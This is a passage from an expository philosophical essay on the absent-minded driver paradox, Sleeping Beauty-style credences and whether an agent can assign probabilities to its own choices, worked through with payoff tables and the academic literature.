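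They call this a paradox because two reasonable principles conflict. One is that you needn't reconsider a good plan unless you get new information or your preferences change. The driver always knew that he would reach an intersection, and he still wants to get home. The other is that at any moment you should do whatever has the highest expected payoff given what you believe. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) add, replying to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, that they find the paradox strongest in this version, because a driver may have no way to choose at random.

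### Planning with a die

If he can choose at random, he can average more than 1. Suppose he rolls a die at each intersection and continues if the number is low enough. The table counts the 36 equally likely pairs of rolls, as if he rolled a second time even on trips that end at the first intersection.

| He continues on | Probability of continuing, p | Disastrous area (0) | Home (4) | Motel (1) | Average payoff |
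|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 30 | 5 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 1 or 2 | 1/3 | 24 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 to 3 | 1/2 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 1.25 |
| 1 to 4 | 2/3 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 1.33 |
| 1 to 5 | 5/6 | 6 | 5 | 25 | 1.25 |
| any number | 1 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 1 |

For any p, he gets home with probability p(1 − p), by continuing once and then turning off, and reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is therefore 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². The slope is 4 − 6p, so the payoff peaks at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Continuing with probability 2/3 is the planning-optimal policy, the best one as judged before the drive begins.

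He has to make a new roll at each intersection. If he tossed a coin in the bar to decide between always continuing and always turning off, he would get 1 half the time and 0 the other half. He would never get home, because he has to continue once and then turn off to get there. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomizing along the way can beat every fixed plan only if the agent is absent-minded, meaning unable to tell apart two points on the same route. They credit this result to a 1957 paper by Isbell.

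The rolls play the same part here as the three states in the student's second table. How the die falls doesn't depend on which rule the driver adopts, so he can use the same 36 pairs to compare all the rules.

### Fixing the chance that this is the first intersection

Suppose the driver settles on p = 2/3 and sets off. He reaches an intersection and wonders which one it is. With this policy he visits the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. As Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* puts it, the odds are 3 to 2 in favour of the first. Let α be his credence that this is the first intersection. Then α = 3/5. (For any p, the same count gives α = 1/(1 + p).)

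He now reconsiders his policy. He assumes he will use whatever p he picks for the rest of the drive, and he keeps α at 3/5 while he compares the options.

1. If this is the first intersection, the whole drive is still ahead of him, and a policy p is worth 4p − 3p².
2. If this is the second, he gets 4 by turning off and 1 by continuing, so p is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p.
3. Weighting these by his credences, he gets 3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p), which comes to (8 + 6p − 9p²)/5.
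4. This is highest when 6 = 18p, so he chooses p = 1/3 and expects 9/5. If he kept to 2/3, he would expect 8/5.

So he decides to continue on a roll of 1 or 2 instead of 1 to 4. *The Absentminded Driver* (Schwarz 2008) gives the same two expected payoffs and identifies the fixed α as the mistake.

As the table shows, trips driven at p = 1/3 have an average payoff of 1. The driver expected 9/5, and his original plan would have given him 4/3. He could also have averaged 1 by always continuing, so he now gains nothing by using a die. He gets home as often as before, on 8 of the 36 pairs of rolls, but he ends up in the disastrous area on 24 pairs instead of 12.

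Turning off was attractive because he thought there was a 2/5 chance that he was already past the dangerous turn, but that figure depended on his plan to continue two thirds of the time. Under the new policy he gets past the first intersection on only one trip in three, so he should be 3/4 confident that any intersection he sees is the first. In effect, he used the old policy to calculate the chance that he had reached the second intersection, while driving under the new one. This is inconsistent, because he would have reasoned the same way at the first intersection and changed his policy there.

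His valuation is odd even if he doesn't change his plan. In the bar, the plan to continue with probability 2/3 is worth 4/3 to him. When he reaches an intersection, the same plan seems to be worth 8/5. In a comment that Piccione and Rubinstein discuss in their reply, Grove and Halpern observe that in the bar he would consider 4/3 a fair payment for calling off the trip, but he would refuse it as soon as he saw an intersection, even though he had been certain that he would see one.

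### Would another number, or a range, be better?

Fixing α at a value other than 3/5 can cause the same trouble. For any fixed α, the driver maximizes α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p). The derivative with respect to p is 7α − 3 − 6αp, so he chooses p = (7α − 3)/(6α) if α is at least 3/7, and always turns off if α is lower.

| α he holds fixed | p he chooses | Payoff he expects | Average payoff of a trip at that p |
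|---|---|---|---|
| 3/7 | 0 | 2.29 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/6 | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| 3/5 | 1/3 | 1.80 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

As α falls, the payoff he expects rises and the payoff he gets falls. The two columns agree only when α is 1, which is also the only value that leads him to the best policy. But a driver with α = 1 is certain that he hasn't passed the first intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein think this is unreasonable for someone who plans to pass it two times out of three.

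He could recalculate α each time he changes his mind. After switching to p = 1/3, he would set α to 3/4, which would make him prefer p = 1/2. He would then set α to 2/3 and prefer p = 5/12. The changes get smaller and p settles at 4/9. At that point α is 9/13, the correct value for a driver who continues with probability 4/9, and he has no further reason to switch. A trip at p = 4/9 is worth about 1.19. So a driver who holds α fixed while he compares policies does worse than one who sticks to the plan he made in the bar, even if his α ends up accurate.

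He could instead admit that he doesn't know α and use a range. The correct α can't be below 1/2, because he can't reach the second intersection more often than the first, so a range from 1/2 to 1 covers every policy he might have. But every p from 1/6 to 2/3 is optimal for some α in that range. If he may choose any of these policies, he may decide to continue only on a roll of 1, which is worth 0.58, less than half of what he could have had.

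The cautious rule that Elga conceded in 2012, which compares options by their lowest expected payoff across the range, does better. Unless the driver is certain to continue, his prospects are worse at the first intersection than at the second, so each policy's lowest expected payoff comes from α = 1, and he chooses p = 2/3. This works only because the range includes 1. Suppose he narrows it to between 0.55 and 0.65, a sensible range around the correct figure for his plan. He would then choose a p of about 0.40 by the same rule, which is a worse choice, worth about 1.12, even though he would know more about where he was.

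### The case for having no prior

The 2012 objector, who used the driver's case to argue against having priors for everything, credited part of the diagnosis to taw, a LessWrong user who had commented on an earlier post, *The Absent-Minded Driver*. Taw argued that the driver can't assume a value of α and use it to choose p, because α depends on p.

Piccione and Rubinstein had raised a similar possibility in 1997. They pointed out that Savage's theory requires states to be independent of the agent's acts, and that "being at the second intersection" is not. They thought one way out of the paradox could be to give up maximizing expected utility when what the agent does at a point affects how likely he is to be there. They did not endorse this answer over the others they discussed, and said they had no firm view.

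A Bayesian who makes a bad choice can usually blame a poor prior and look for better evidence. The homeowner deciding about insurance, for example, should want a more accurate probability of fire. The driver can't fix his problem this way, because every α below 1 leads him to a policy worse than the best one, and α = 1 is accurate only for a driver who always turns off. So no value he could fix in advance would both lead him to the best policy and be correct once he followed it.

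The driver also doesn't need a credence about which intersection he is at, because the formula 4p − 3p² doesn't contain α. He can choose p = 2/3 by working out how likely each policy is to take him home, to the motel or into the disastrous area. The host in the last section lost nothing by having no credence that both his guests would come, but the driver seems to do better without α, since using it lowers his average payoff by a third of a unit.

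The student, too, can decide to study using only the 0.9 and the 0.2, and an overall probability of passing would add nothing. But both he and the driver still rely on probabilities for what will happen given each choice, and without them neither could decide by expected utility. The objection is therefore plausible only as a claim about the unconditional probability of something that depends on the agent's choice.

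Even so, the driver can reasonably have such a probability. Suppose he has settled on p = 2/3 and doesn't intend to change it, and a passenger who has just woken up asks whether this is the first intersection. "Probably, about 60%" seems like a good answer. He correctly calculated that figure from how often his policy takes him to each intersection. His mistake was to keep using 60% when he considered policies that would have changed it.

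Several of Piccione and Rubinstein's critics also think the fault lies in how they analysed the problem. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox or inconsistency. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that a decision problem should never leave the agent unsure which of two choices on the same route he is making. Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, offer a model in which the driver reasons beforehand about how absent-minded he will be, and the states no longer depend on his act. A Bayesian can accept any of these replies without accepting that some propositions should have no probability.

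## Is the fault in having the probability, or in using it wrongly?

The driver went wrong by using a credence of 3/5 to judge policies that would have changed that credence. A Bayesian could say instead that he had the wrong probability. The commenter who brought up transparency in 2012 similarly claimed that when a probability depends on your decision, any value you know beforehand must be wrong.

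If that is the whole problem, a driver with the right α should choose well. He could work out a new α for each policy he considers, or keep a single α and accept a policy only if α turns out to be right for it. On a straightforward calculation, neither method leads him to continue two thirds of the time.

### A new α for each policy

The correct α for a driver who continues with probability p is 1/(1 + p). If he puts this into the formula from the last section, α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p), he gets

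[(4p − 3p²) + p(4 − 3p)]/(1 + p) = (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p).

This is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53, where he expects 1.67. A trip at that policy is actually worth about 1.275. That is more than the 1 he got by holding α at 3/5 but less than the 4/3 from his original plan, even though he used the correct α for every policy he considered.

In the 36 pairs of die rolls, the driver reaches one intersection on each trip to the disastrous area and two on each trip home or to the motel, which explains what went wrong.

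| p | Disastrous area, home, motel | Intersections he sees | Average payoff per intersection | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 24, 8, 4 | 48 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 18, 9, 9 | 54 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 12, 8, 16 | 60 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| 5/6 | 6, 5, 25 | 66 | 1.36 | 1.25 |

The new formula gives the average payoff per intersection. It counts each trip's payoff once for every intersection on the way, so a night at home or at the motel counts twice and a disaster counts once. If he moves from p = 2/3 to p = 1/2, six more trips end in disaster and his total payoff over the 36 trips falls from 48 to 45. But he also reaches six fewer intersections, and the average goes up.

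A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Absent-Minded Driver* said that the formula (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p) double counts the trips on which the driver visits both intersections, since he makes the decision twice but gets paid only once. The commenter thought the formula still gave the right figure for a driver who wants to bet on his payoff, provided that someone offers him a separate bet at every intersection.

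*The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) gives an example of such a bet. The passenger's trip ends at the first turn half the time, at the second a quarter of the time, and at the motel a quarter of the time. At each intersection he can pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if he reaches the motel. Before he leaves, the ticket looks like a bad buy, because a one in four chance of $100 is worth $25. But in four typical trips he sees six intersections, two of them on the trip that ends at the motel. At an intersection he should therefore be 1/3 confident of reaching the motel, which makes the ticket worth $33.33. If he buys every ticket, he makes an average of $5 a trip.

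So the credence you get by counting intersections is a good guide for the passenger, who buys a new ticket at each one, but not for the driver, who gets home only once however many he passes.

Another commenter on the same post rejected the diagnosis and said the fault was in α itself. The driver has to use the same α at both intersections, the commenter argued, so it must be wrong at one or both of them, and any calculation that uses it must contain an error. The same argument would count against a credence of 1/2 that a fair coin will land heads. The coin will land heads or it won't, but 1/2 is still useful for betting on it. The driver's credence of 3/5 matches how often he is at the first intersection, and he can't make it more accurate without remembering more.

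### Choosing for one intersection only

In the calculations so far, the driver imagines changing his policy at both intersections. Aumann, Hart and Perry object that when he is at one intersection, he can decide only what to do there, though he knows that he would reason the same way at the other.

Let q be the probability with which the driver expects to continue at the other intersection, and let p be the probability he chooses for continuing at this one. His credence that this is the first intersection is 1/(1 + q). It depends on q because if he is at the second intersection, the other one is the first, and he must have continued there to reach the second.

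1. If he is at the first intersection, he gets past it with probability p. The second is then worth 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q, so his choice is worth p(4 − 3q).
2. If he is at the second, his choice is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p.
3. Weighting these by 1/(1 + q) and q/(1 + q), he expects (4p + 4q − 6pq)/(1 + q).
4. The slope with respect to p is (4 − 6q)/(1 + q).

As Arbital points out, the slope doesn't depend on p. If q is below 2/3, he should continue for certain, and if q is above 2/3, he should turn off for certain. Neither choice can match what he expects to do at the other intersection, since always continuing would mean q = 1 and always turning off would mean q = 0. At q = 2/3 the slope is zero, so every p is worth 8/5 and he has no reason to depart from 2/3. A policy is action-optimal if it is best for the present intersection given that he follows the same policy at the other one.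 Here the only action-optimal policy is the one he planned in the bar, which is why Aumann, Hart and Perry see no paradox or inconsistency in the driver's case.

He still gives each intersection its own weight, but this doesn't bring back the double counting, because he credits each decision only with what it changes, given the other. When the effect of a small change at each intersection is weighted by how often he gets there, the two effects add up to the effect of making that change to the whole policy. The trip's value is 4p − 3p², so its slope is 4 − 6p. He gets this slope divided by 1 + q, which can't change its sign. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the general version of this result. In any problem where an agent forgets, the policies from which it would not want to deviate just once are exactly those that pass the first-order test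 for a maximum of the planning payoff. A policy passes if, roughly, no small change to it would raise the payoff to first order.

A policy can pass that test without being the best one. Suppose the driver gets 1 for turning off at the first intersection, 0 for turning off at the second and 2 for the motel. He should obviously always continue. But if he expects to turn off whenever he can, he infers that he is at the first intersection. Driving on would take him to the second, where he would turn off and get 0, so he prefers to take the 1 now. Always turning off is therefore action-optimal, and so is always continuing, although it pays twice as much. (Continuing with probability 1/4 is a third action-optimal policy, worth only 7/8.)

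Aumann, Hart and Perry accept that this can happen. Piccione and Rubinstein report them as answering that an absent-minded driver can coordinate his decisions only at the planning stage. That is reasonable, but it means that the driver chooses the best policy when he plans in the bar, and his reasoning at the intersection only confirms that he shouldn't depart from it.

For larger problems, an agent has a practical reason to settle for less than the planning optimum. Finding the optimum is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. When Tewolde and colleagues generated 61 problems with forgetful agents, a commercial program that looks for the true optimum failed on all but tiny ones. Methods that look for policies an agent wouldn't deviate from on a single occasion worked on much larger problems. The best of these methods, a family called regret matching, often found policies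 with higher payoffs than the standard method, so it matters which of these policies an agent ends up with.

A driver who can't randomize has no action-optimal policy, because whichever of his two plans he adopts, he then has a reason to switch to the other. The LessWrong post *The Absent-Minded Driver* counts this against the approach, since always continuing is still the best plan for such a driver. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends the approach to games with several players and proves that every finite game has at least one solution of this kind, though the driver's solution requires him to randomize.

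### Is the driver one agent or two?

Piccione and Rubinstein don't see why a driver must treat his behaviour at the other intersection as fixed. Aumann, Hart and Perry had complained that controlling it would take some "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein asked what process could convince a driver that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do later, when he knows he'll be in an identical situation. Milano and Perea similarly argue that the driver at the two intersections is one person with the same beliefs and habits of thought, so if one part of his reasoning leads him to change his choice at one intersection, he should expect it to do the same at the other.

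This is much the same disagreement as over Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist holds fixed what the driver does at the other intersection, because the driver's choice at this one doesn't cause it, while an evidential decision theorist lets it vary, because the choice is excellent evidence of it. Schwarz (2015) remarks in *Lost memories and useless coins* that neither Piccione and Rubinstein nor their critics mention the connection.

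Gilboa's version has two explicit agents. Nature picks one at random to act at the first intersection, and the other acts at the second if the car gets that far. They get the same payoff, and neither knows who went first. Each agent acts at most once, so neither is absent-minded. If your partner continues with probability q, you act first with probability 1/2 and second with probability q/2. So when you find yourself at an intersection, your credence that it is the first should be 1/(1 + q). This number depends on your partner's policy and not on your choice, so you can hold it fixed while you compare your options.

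If both agents follow the same policy, that policy must be p = 2/3. But the game also has a solution in which one always turns off and the other always continues. Half the time the one who turns off goes first, and they end up in the disastrous area. The rest of the time they get home. The average payoff is 2, which no single driver could achieve, since he can't follow different policies at intersections he can't tell apart. Piccione and Rubinstein take this as a sign that Gilboa has changed the problem. They find it hard to believe that anyone would think of the drive home as a game between two selves, each equally likely to go first.

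*On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) offers some support for Gilboa's broader claim that the fault lies in how Piccione and Rubinstein model the problem. In its version of the theory, a story about an absent-minded person isn't contradictory in itself, and absent-mindedness can be accommodated. But a fault in the model wouldn't show that the driver should have no credence about where he is, since Gilboa's agents have one and use it.

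### Sleeping Beauty

The whole policy can also vary without double counting. The method comes from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, which Adam Elga made well known in 2000. Researchers put a woman to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

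Thirders say 1/3. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of her awakenings would follow heads. Halfers say 1/2. She knew all along that she would wake up at least once, so waking tells her nothing about the coin. The driver's first die roll is like Beauty's coin, because it determines whether he will find himself at an intersection once or twice. A thirder driver gives equal weight to every intersection. A halfer driver gives equal weight to every trip, and if a trip includes two intersections, he divides its weight between them. For p = 2/3 they disagree as follows:

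| Where he is | Thirder | Halfer |
|---|---|---|
| First intersection, and will turn off | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| First intersection, and will continue | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| Second intersection | 2/5 | 1/3 |

The thirder's α is 3/5 and the halfer's is 2/3. In general, the halfer assigns credences of 1 − p, p/2 and p/2 to the three rows, so his α is 1 − p/2.

In his 2008 draft, subtitled "no paradox for halfers", Schwarz used these credences to calculate the value of a policy at an intersection. The driver gets 0 if he is at the first intersection and will turn off. If he is at the first and will continue, or is already at the second, his expected payoff is 4 − 3p. He gives each of these two cases credence p/2, so his overall expected payoff is p/2 × (4 − 3p) + p/2 × (4 − 3p) = 4p − 3p², the same as when he planned in the bar. So the halfer plans to continue with probability 2/3 and has no reason to change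 his mind at an intersection.

Grove and Halpern had found the same thing in their comment on Piccione and Rubinstein's paper. They divided the probability of each route among the intersections on it, and showed that a policy then has the same expected payoff at an intersection as it had before the drive.

A halfer has to follow this reasoning all the way through. It isn't enough to put α = 1 − p/2 into the old formula, as one commenter on the LessWrong post did. That gives

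(1 − p/2)(4p − 3p²) + (p/2)(4 − 3p) = 6p − 6.5p² + 1.5p³,

which is highest at about p = 0.577. A trip at that policy is worth about 1.31. The old formula assumes that a driver at the first intersection will continue with probability p. When p = 2/3, it therefore gives a credence of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 to being at the first intersection and about to continue, while the halfer's credence is 1/3. The commenter had taken α from one view and the chance of continuing from the other.

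The halfer's way of getting 4p − 3p² creates a problem. Suppose someone tells him that he is at the first intersection. He now has to rule out the last row of the table, and the remaining two are equally likely. So he is only 50% confident that his roll will tell him to continue, although he hasn't rolled the die yet and knows that four of its six faces say "continue". Most people would say 2/3. In *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz notes that the driver doesn't violate David Lewis's original principle connecting credence and chance, because it is about an agent's initial credences and the driver's are not initial. Even if that is right, it seems odd for the driver's uncertainty about the roll to come from something unrelated to the die.

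The 2008 draft concluded that anyone who applies decision theory to such a case should be a halfer. Schwarz's 2015 paper argues more broadly that the analysis depends on two separate choices, between halfing and thirding and between evidential and causal decision theory, and that all four combinations lead to different solutions. The driver who chose 0.53 is an evidential thirder. A causal thirder ends up at 2/3, where all his options look equally good, and an evidential halfer picks 2/3 because it looks best. According to the 2008 draft, a causal halfer should always continue if he expects to continue with a probability below about 0.74, and always turn off if he expects a higher one.

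Schwarz also considers a driver without a die. Let c be the driver's credence that he will continue. He knows that he'll do the same at both intersections, so he divides his credence among three cases: he is at the first and would continue at the second (c/2), he is at the first and would turn off at the second (1 − c), or he is at the second (c/2). Continuing now would get him 1, 4 and 1 in these cases, or 4 − 3c on average. Turning off would get him 0, 0 and 4, or 2c on average. These averages are equal at c = 4/5. A causal decision theorist should therefore turn off if he is more than 80% confident that he'll continue, and continue if he is less confident. An evidential decision theorist avoids this problem, because he expects to reach the motel if he continues and to meet disaster if he turns off.

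*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) treats two of the four combinations as well motivated, namely causal decision theory with thirding and evidential decision theory with a form of halfing. Under both, an agent who follows the planning-optimal policy never wants to depart from it. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) notes that the two agree completely when an agent forgets things but never faces the same situation twice on one route. The thirder gives long trips extra weight, which is harmless if he counts only the effect of one decision at each intersection but harmful if he counts the effect of all of them each time. The halfer divides a trip's weight among its intersections, so he can count the whole effect at each one.

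That is a good reason to think a credence and a decision rule have to fit each other, but not to call either credence incorrect. In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) similarly argues that Beauty's best betting strategy is the same beforehand and when she wakes, and that it seems to change only to people who assume she should maximize the expected value of her bets.

### Does the driver learn something at the intersection?

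Milano and Perea are thirders who accept that the driver should change his mind. They think reaching an intersection gives him new information. In one of their models, the trip has two periods. A driver who turns off at the first intersection spends the second period on the way to the disastrous area, so a driver who sees an intersection can rule out that he has already turned off.

Before the driver sets off, the probabilities are p² for the motel, p(1 − p) for home and 1 − p for disaster. Milano and Perea divide each of these equally between the two periods. When the driver sees an intersection, he discards the half of disaster's probability assigned to the second period. The remaining probability is p² + p(1 − p) + (1 − p)/2, or (1 + p)/2. His expected payoff is therefore (4p − 3p²) divided by (1 + p)/2. This is again (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which peaks at p ≈ 0.53.

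They conclude that the driver should pick 2/3 if he has to choose a policy in the bar and can't change it, but 0.53 if he may choose when he gets to an intersection, even though he could have foreseen the change. They consider this consistent because he has updated on evidence in the ordinary Bayesian way. They also see no rational way for him to commit himself beforehand, because he would later regret committing to 2/3, and committing to 0.53 looks wrong in the bar. They recognize that treating disaster as if it lay entirely in the first period would make 2/3 the right answer again, but they reject this because of a theorem about bets.

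Their account explains how a careful driver could come to prefer 0.53, but drivers who followed Milano and Perea's advice would average 1.275 per trip, while drivers who kept to their plans would average 1.333. Every driver in both groups reaches the first intersection, so even those about to turn onto the disastrous road learn that they aren't on it yet. The driver may be right to update his credence about where he is, but if he cares about how the trip ends, the average over intersections is the wrong quantity to maximize.

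Their other model avoids the problem by defining absent-mindedness differently. If the driver isn't paying attention at an intersection, he misses it and drives on, whatever he planned to do. Before he sets off, he has separate credences that he will miss neither intersection, only the first, only the second, or both. Suppose these are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If he plans to continue, he gets 1. If he plans to turn off, he gets home if he misses only the first intersection and reaches the motel if he misses both, so his expected payoff is 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.3.

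When he notices an intersection, he can rule out having missed both. Turning off is then worth 0.3/0.9 × 4, or about 1.33, and continuing is still worth 1, so he sticks to his plan. He would do so whatever the four credences were, because both plans lead to the motel in the case he has ruled out. His choice of plan doesn't affect how attentive he is, so he can fix all four credences in advance without harm. This solves the problem for an inattentive driver, but Piccione and Rubinstein's driver has a different problem, because he notices every intersection and can't remember the ones he has passed.

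### Is "this is the first intersection" a proposition at all?

Some people would rather drop α. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that a proper event has to be clearly true or clearly false on each run of an experiment. "I am at the first intersection and not at the second" isn't a proper event by this standard, because on some trips the driver is at both, one after the other. "I am at the first intersection or the second" is one, but it is true on every trip, so it can't change any of his credences. On this view he has no probability to misuse, and he can go back to maximizing 4p − 3p².

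This has some merit. Milano and Perea also complain that in most accounts, being at the first intersection and being at the second aren't mutually exclusive from the bar's point of view. Piccione and Rubinstein defined α as a long-run frequency partly for this reason, and warned that although their definition looks like Bayes' formula, the denominator can be greater than one (for p = 2/3, it is 5/3).

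But the driver can make the same mistake without α. "Today's trip will reach the second intersection" is true or false on every trip, so it passes the commenter's test. Its probability is 2/3 under the plan he made in the bar. If he holds that probability fixed while choosing the best policy, he expects 2/3 × (4 − 3p), because reaching the second intersection is worth 4 − 3p. This is highest at p = 0, so he decides always to turn off, expecting 8/3, and gets 0, which is worse than the result of his mistake with α.

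### When α is correct and the policy is poor

The second way to give the driver a correct α was to let him hold it fixed while he compares policies, as long as it is correct for the policy he chooses. The driver in the last section who kept recalculating α ended up in this position, with p = 4/9 and α = 9/13. Those are the only values that satisfy both p = (7α − 3)/(6α), the best policy for a fixed α, and α = 1/(1 + p), the correct α for a given policy.

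This α is not arbitrary. Piccione and Rubinstein credit the economist Bart Lipman with describing the approach, and they give a test that only this policy passes. At each intersection, the driver runs a computer program that tells him what to do. After seeing its answer, he can replace it with a program that always uses some other probability of continuing. If he trusts his own reasoning, he should never want to switch. He would switch from 2/3 to 1/3, just as he changed his mind in the last section, but he would not switch from 4/9 to any other probability. Piccione and Rubinstein add that it is easy to devise another test that 4/9 would fail.

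A trip at 4/9 is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, and the driver could have had 4/3. He doesn't notice because of how he values the alternatives:

| Policy | Value with α held at 9/13 | Average payoff of a trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.62 | 1 |
| 4/9 | 1.64 | 1.19 |
| 2/3 | 1.54 | 1.33 |

He thinks that moving to 2/3 would lower his expected payoff by about 0.10, when it would raise it by about 0.15. His α of 9/13 is correct only for his current policy, but he uses it to evaluate every policy on his list. If he moved to 2/3, more of his drives would get past the dangerous turn, and α would fall to 3/5.

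The claim that any value he knows must be wrong is too strong, because this driver knows α and is right about it. His mistake is holding α constant across policies that would change it. Using a true probability this way can lead to as bad a choice as using a false one, and checking α against his final choice won't reveal the mistake.

The result depends on what else the driver holds constant. Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver and Piccione and Rubinstein's driver both keep α at 3/5 while comparing their options. The first finds no fault with continuing two thirds of the time, but the second concludes that he should continue only one third of the time. They disagree because the first also keeps his behaviour at the other intersection fixed, while the second lets it vary. Since α depends on how often the driver continues at the first intersection, he can fix both α and that behaviour or let both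 vary, but he can't consistently fix only α.

Joseph Halpern found another way to make a fixed α safe. He assumed that the driver reviews his plan only the first time he reaches an intersection, and then follows whatever he decides. Under that assumption, α = 1 is correct during the review whichever policy the driver adopts, and he chooses 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein wondered how a driver could know that this was his first review. If he wants to change the plan, he might infer that he hadn't had the chance before, but if the review confirms the plan, he could just as well be at the second intersection.

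Each of these calculations needs a probability for what the driver himself will do. He can be sure that α is 9/13 only if he is sure, while still deciding, that he'll continue with probability 4/9.

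## Can an agent have a probability for its own choice?

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that someone who is deciding what to do should not have a probability for what she will decide. Wolfgang Spohn had defended a similar view in 1977, as had Gilboa in *Can Free Choice Be Known?* (1994). Spohn expected nearly everyone to find it absurd to have subjective probabilities for things under one's own control.

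Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separates two versions of the view. The weak thesis is that an agent who is choosing does not give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that she gives them no probabilities at all. Levi applies both theses only to the choice she is making now, so the woman with the job offer could be 70% confident today about a decision she won't start thinking about until Friday.

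If the strong thesis is right, much of the 2012 objection to having priors for everything is also right, because one missing probability leads to others. The student has a credence of 0.9 that he will pass if he studies and 0.2 that he will pass if he doesn't. These fit an overall credence of 0.5 that he will pass only if his credence that he will study is 3/7. So if he can't have a credence that he will study, he can't have an overall credence that he will pass either.

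Rabinowicz notes that the absent-minded driver is a difficult case for the strong thesis. The driver needs an estimate of what he will do at the other intersection. But he knows that he reasons the same way at both, so the estimate also applies to the choice in front of him.

### Betting on your own act

Spohn's main argument is about bets. Suppose a diner is choosing between red and white wine, and white is worth $4 more to her than red. A friend offers her one of two tickets that pay out if she orders red:

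| Price | Prize | Price divided by prize | Gain if she orders red | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $15 | 2/3 | $5 | Buy the ticket and order red |
| $4 | $6 | 2/3 | $2 | Refuse the ticket and order white |

If these were small bets on the weather, she would want both or neither, depending on whether she thought rain more than 2/3 likely. With the wine, she can make sure she wins, so all that matters is whether the gain is more than $4. The odds she accepts therefore don't measure how confident she is that she will order red, and Spohn concludes that she has no such credence.

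Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, find the same result in Ramsey's theory, which defines credences by the gambles an agent would choose. If you offer someone a prize for accepting a gamble, you only make the gamble more valuable, so you can't infer from her response how likely she thought she was to accept it.

Spohn's argument assumes that the diner is certain she would order red if she bought the $10 ticket. Rabinowicz thinks she might not be certain, but he finds a version of the argument that doesn't need the assumption. In this version, merely offering her the ticket makes it more likely that she will order red, so the offer changes the probability it was supposed to measure. But offering a ticket on next Friday's wine would also change the probability, and Levi wants people to be able to predict what they will do next Friday.

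Rabinowicz accepts that an agent can't have ordinary betting odds for her present options, but he denies that a probability has to be a betting rate. Hájek denies this too in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying and his confidence would drop. That doesn't show that he has no credence about it now. James Joyce made a similar reply to Levi in 2002. Liu and Price quote him as saying that the problem with bets shows only that probabilities for acts are hard to measure.

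Rabinowicz also describes a bet that could measure an agent's probabilities for her own choices. Suppose the diner is 70% confident that she will order red. She must agree on a price for a ticket that pays $100 if she does, before she finds out whether she will be the buyer or the seller. At $70, the ticket has an expected value of zero for either side. At $60, she would expect to gain $10 by buying and lose $10 by selling. If she has no idea which side she will be on, and judges the deal by its lowest expected value, she will agree only to $70. The deal gives her no incentive to order red, since she might turn out to be the seller. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so ignorant about a deal, and that the result depends on the diner's decision rule. Under Levi's rule for choosing with imprecise probabilities, she would turn down even the $70 deal.

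### Is an act you are certain not to do still an option?

Levi has another argument that starts from bets. Suppose the diner prefers white and her credences about her order match her betting prices.

1. If she is certain that she won't do something, it is not an option for her.
2. She would pay any price up to $100 for a $100 ticket on white, because she can buy the ticket and order white. Her credence in white is therefore 1, and her credence in red is 0.
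3. So red is not an option for her.
4. The same reasoning removes every option that it would be irrational to choose, which leaves the principles of rational choice with nothing to rule out.

Levi finds this last result unacceptable, so he drops the assumption that she has such credences. He allows that she could have them as long as she didn't use them to calculate expected values, but he thinks they would then be a "useless epiphenomenon".

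Rabinowicz grants the first step for the sake of argument and rejects the second. The diner is willing to buy the ticket and order white, but it doesn't follow that she is willing to buy the ticket. He compares her to a motorist behind a slow car. The motorist is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but if he has any doubt that he will change lanes, he shouldn't accelerate. Levi replies that buying the ticket and ordering white is a single option, so if she chooses it, she can't doubt which wine she will order.

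Hájek objects to the second step as well, because it again treats credences as betting rates. He adds that a rational agent needn't be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she is, she may not have worked out which option is rational, and then she can't be sure which one she will choose. He also describes a diner who likes both wines equally and decides to toss a fair coin to choose between them. She knows the chance of each, so she ought to be 50% confident that she will have red.

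The first step depends on what "option" means. If an option is something the agent is able to do, the step is false, because she can be certain that she will order white and still be able to order red. Levi uses "option" to mean something the agent's beliefs don't rule out.

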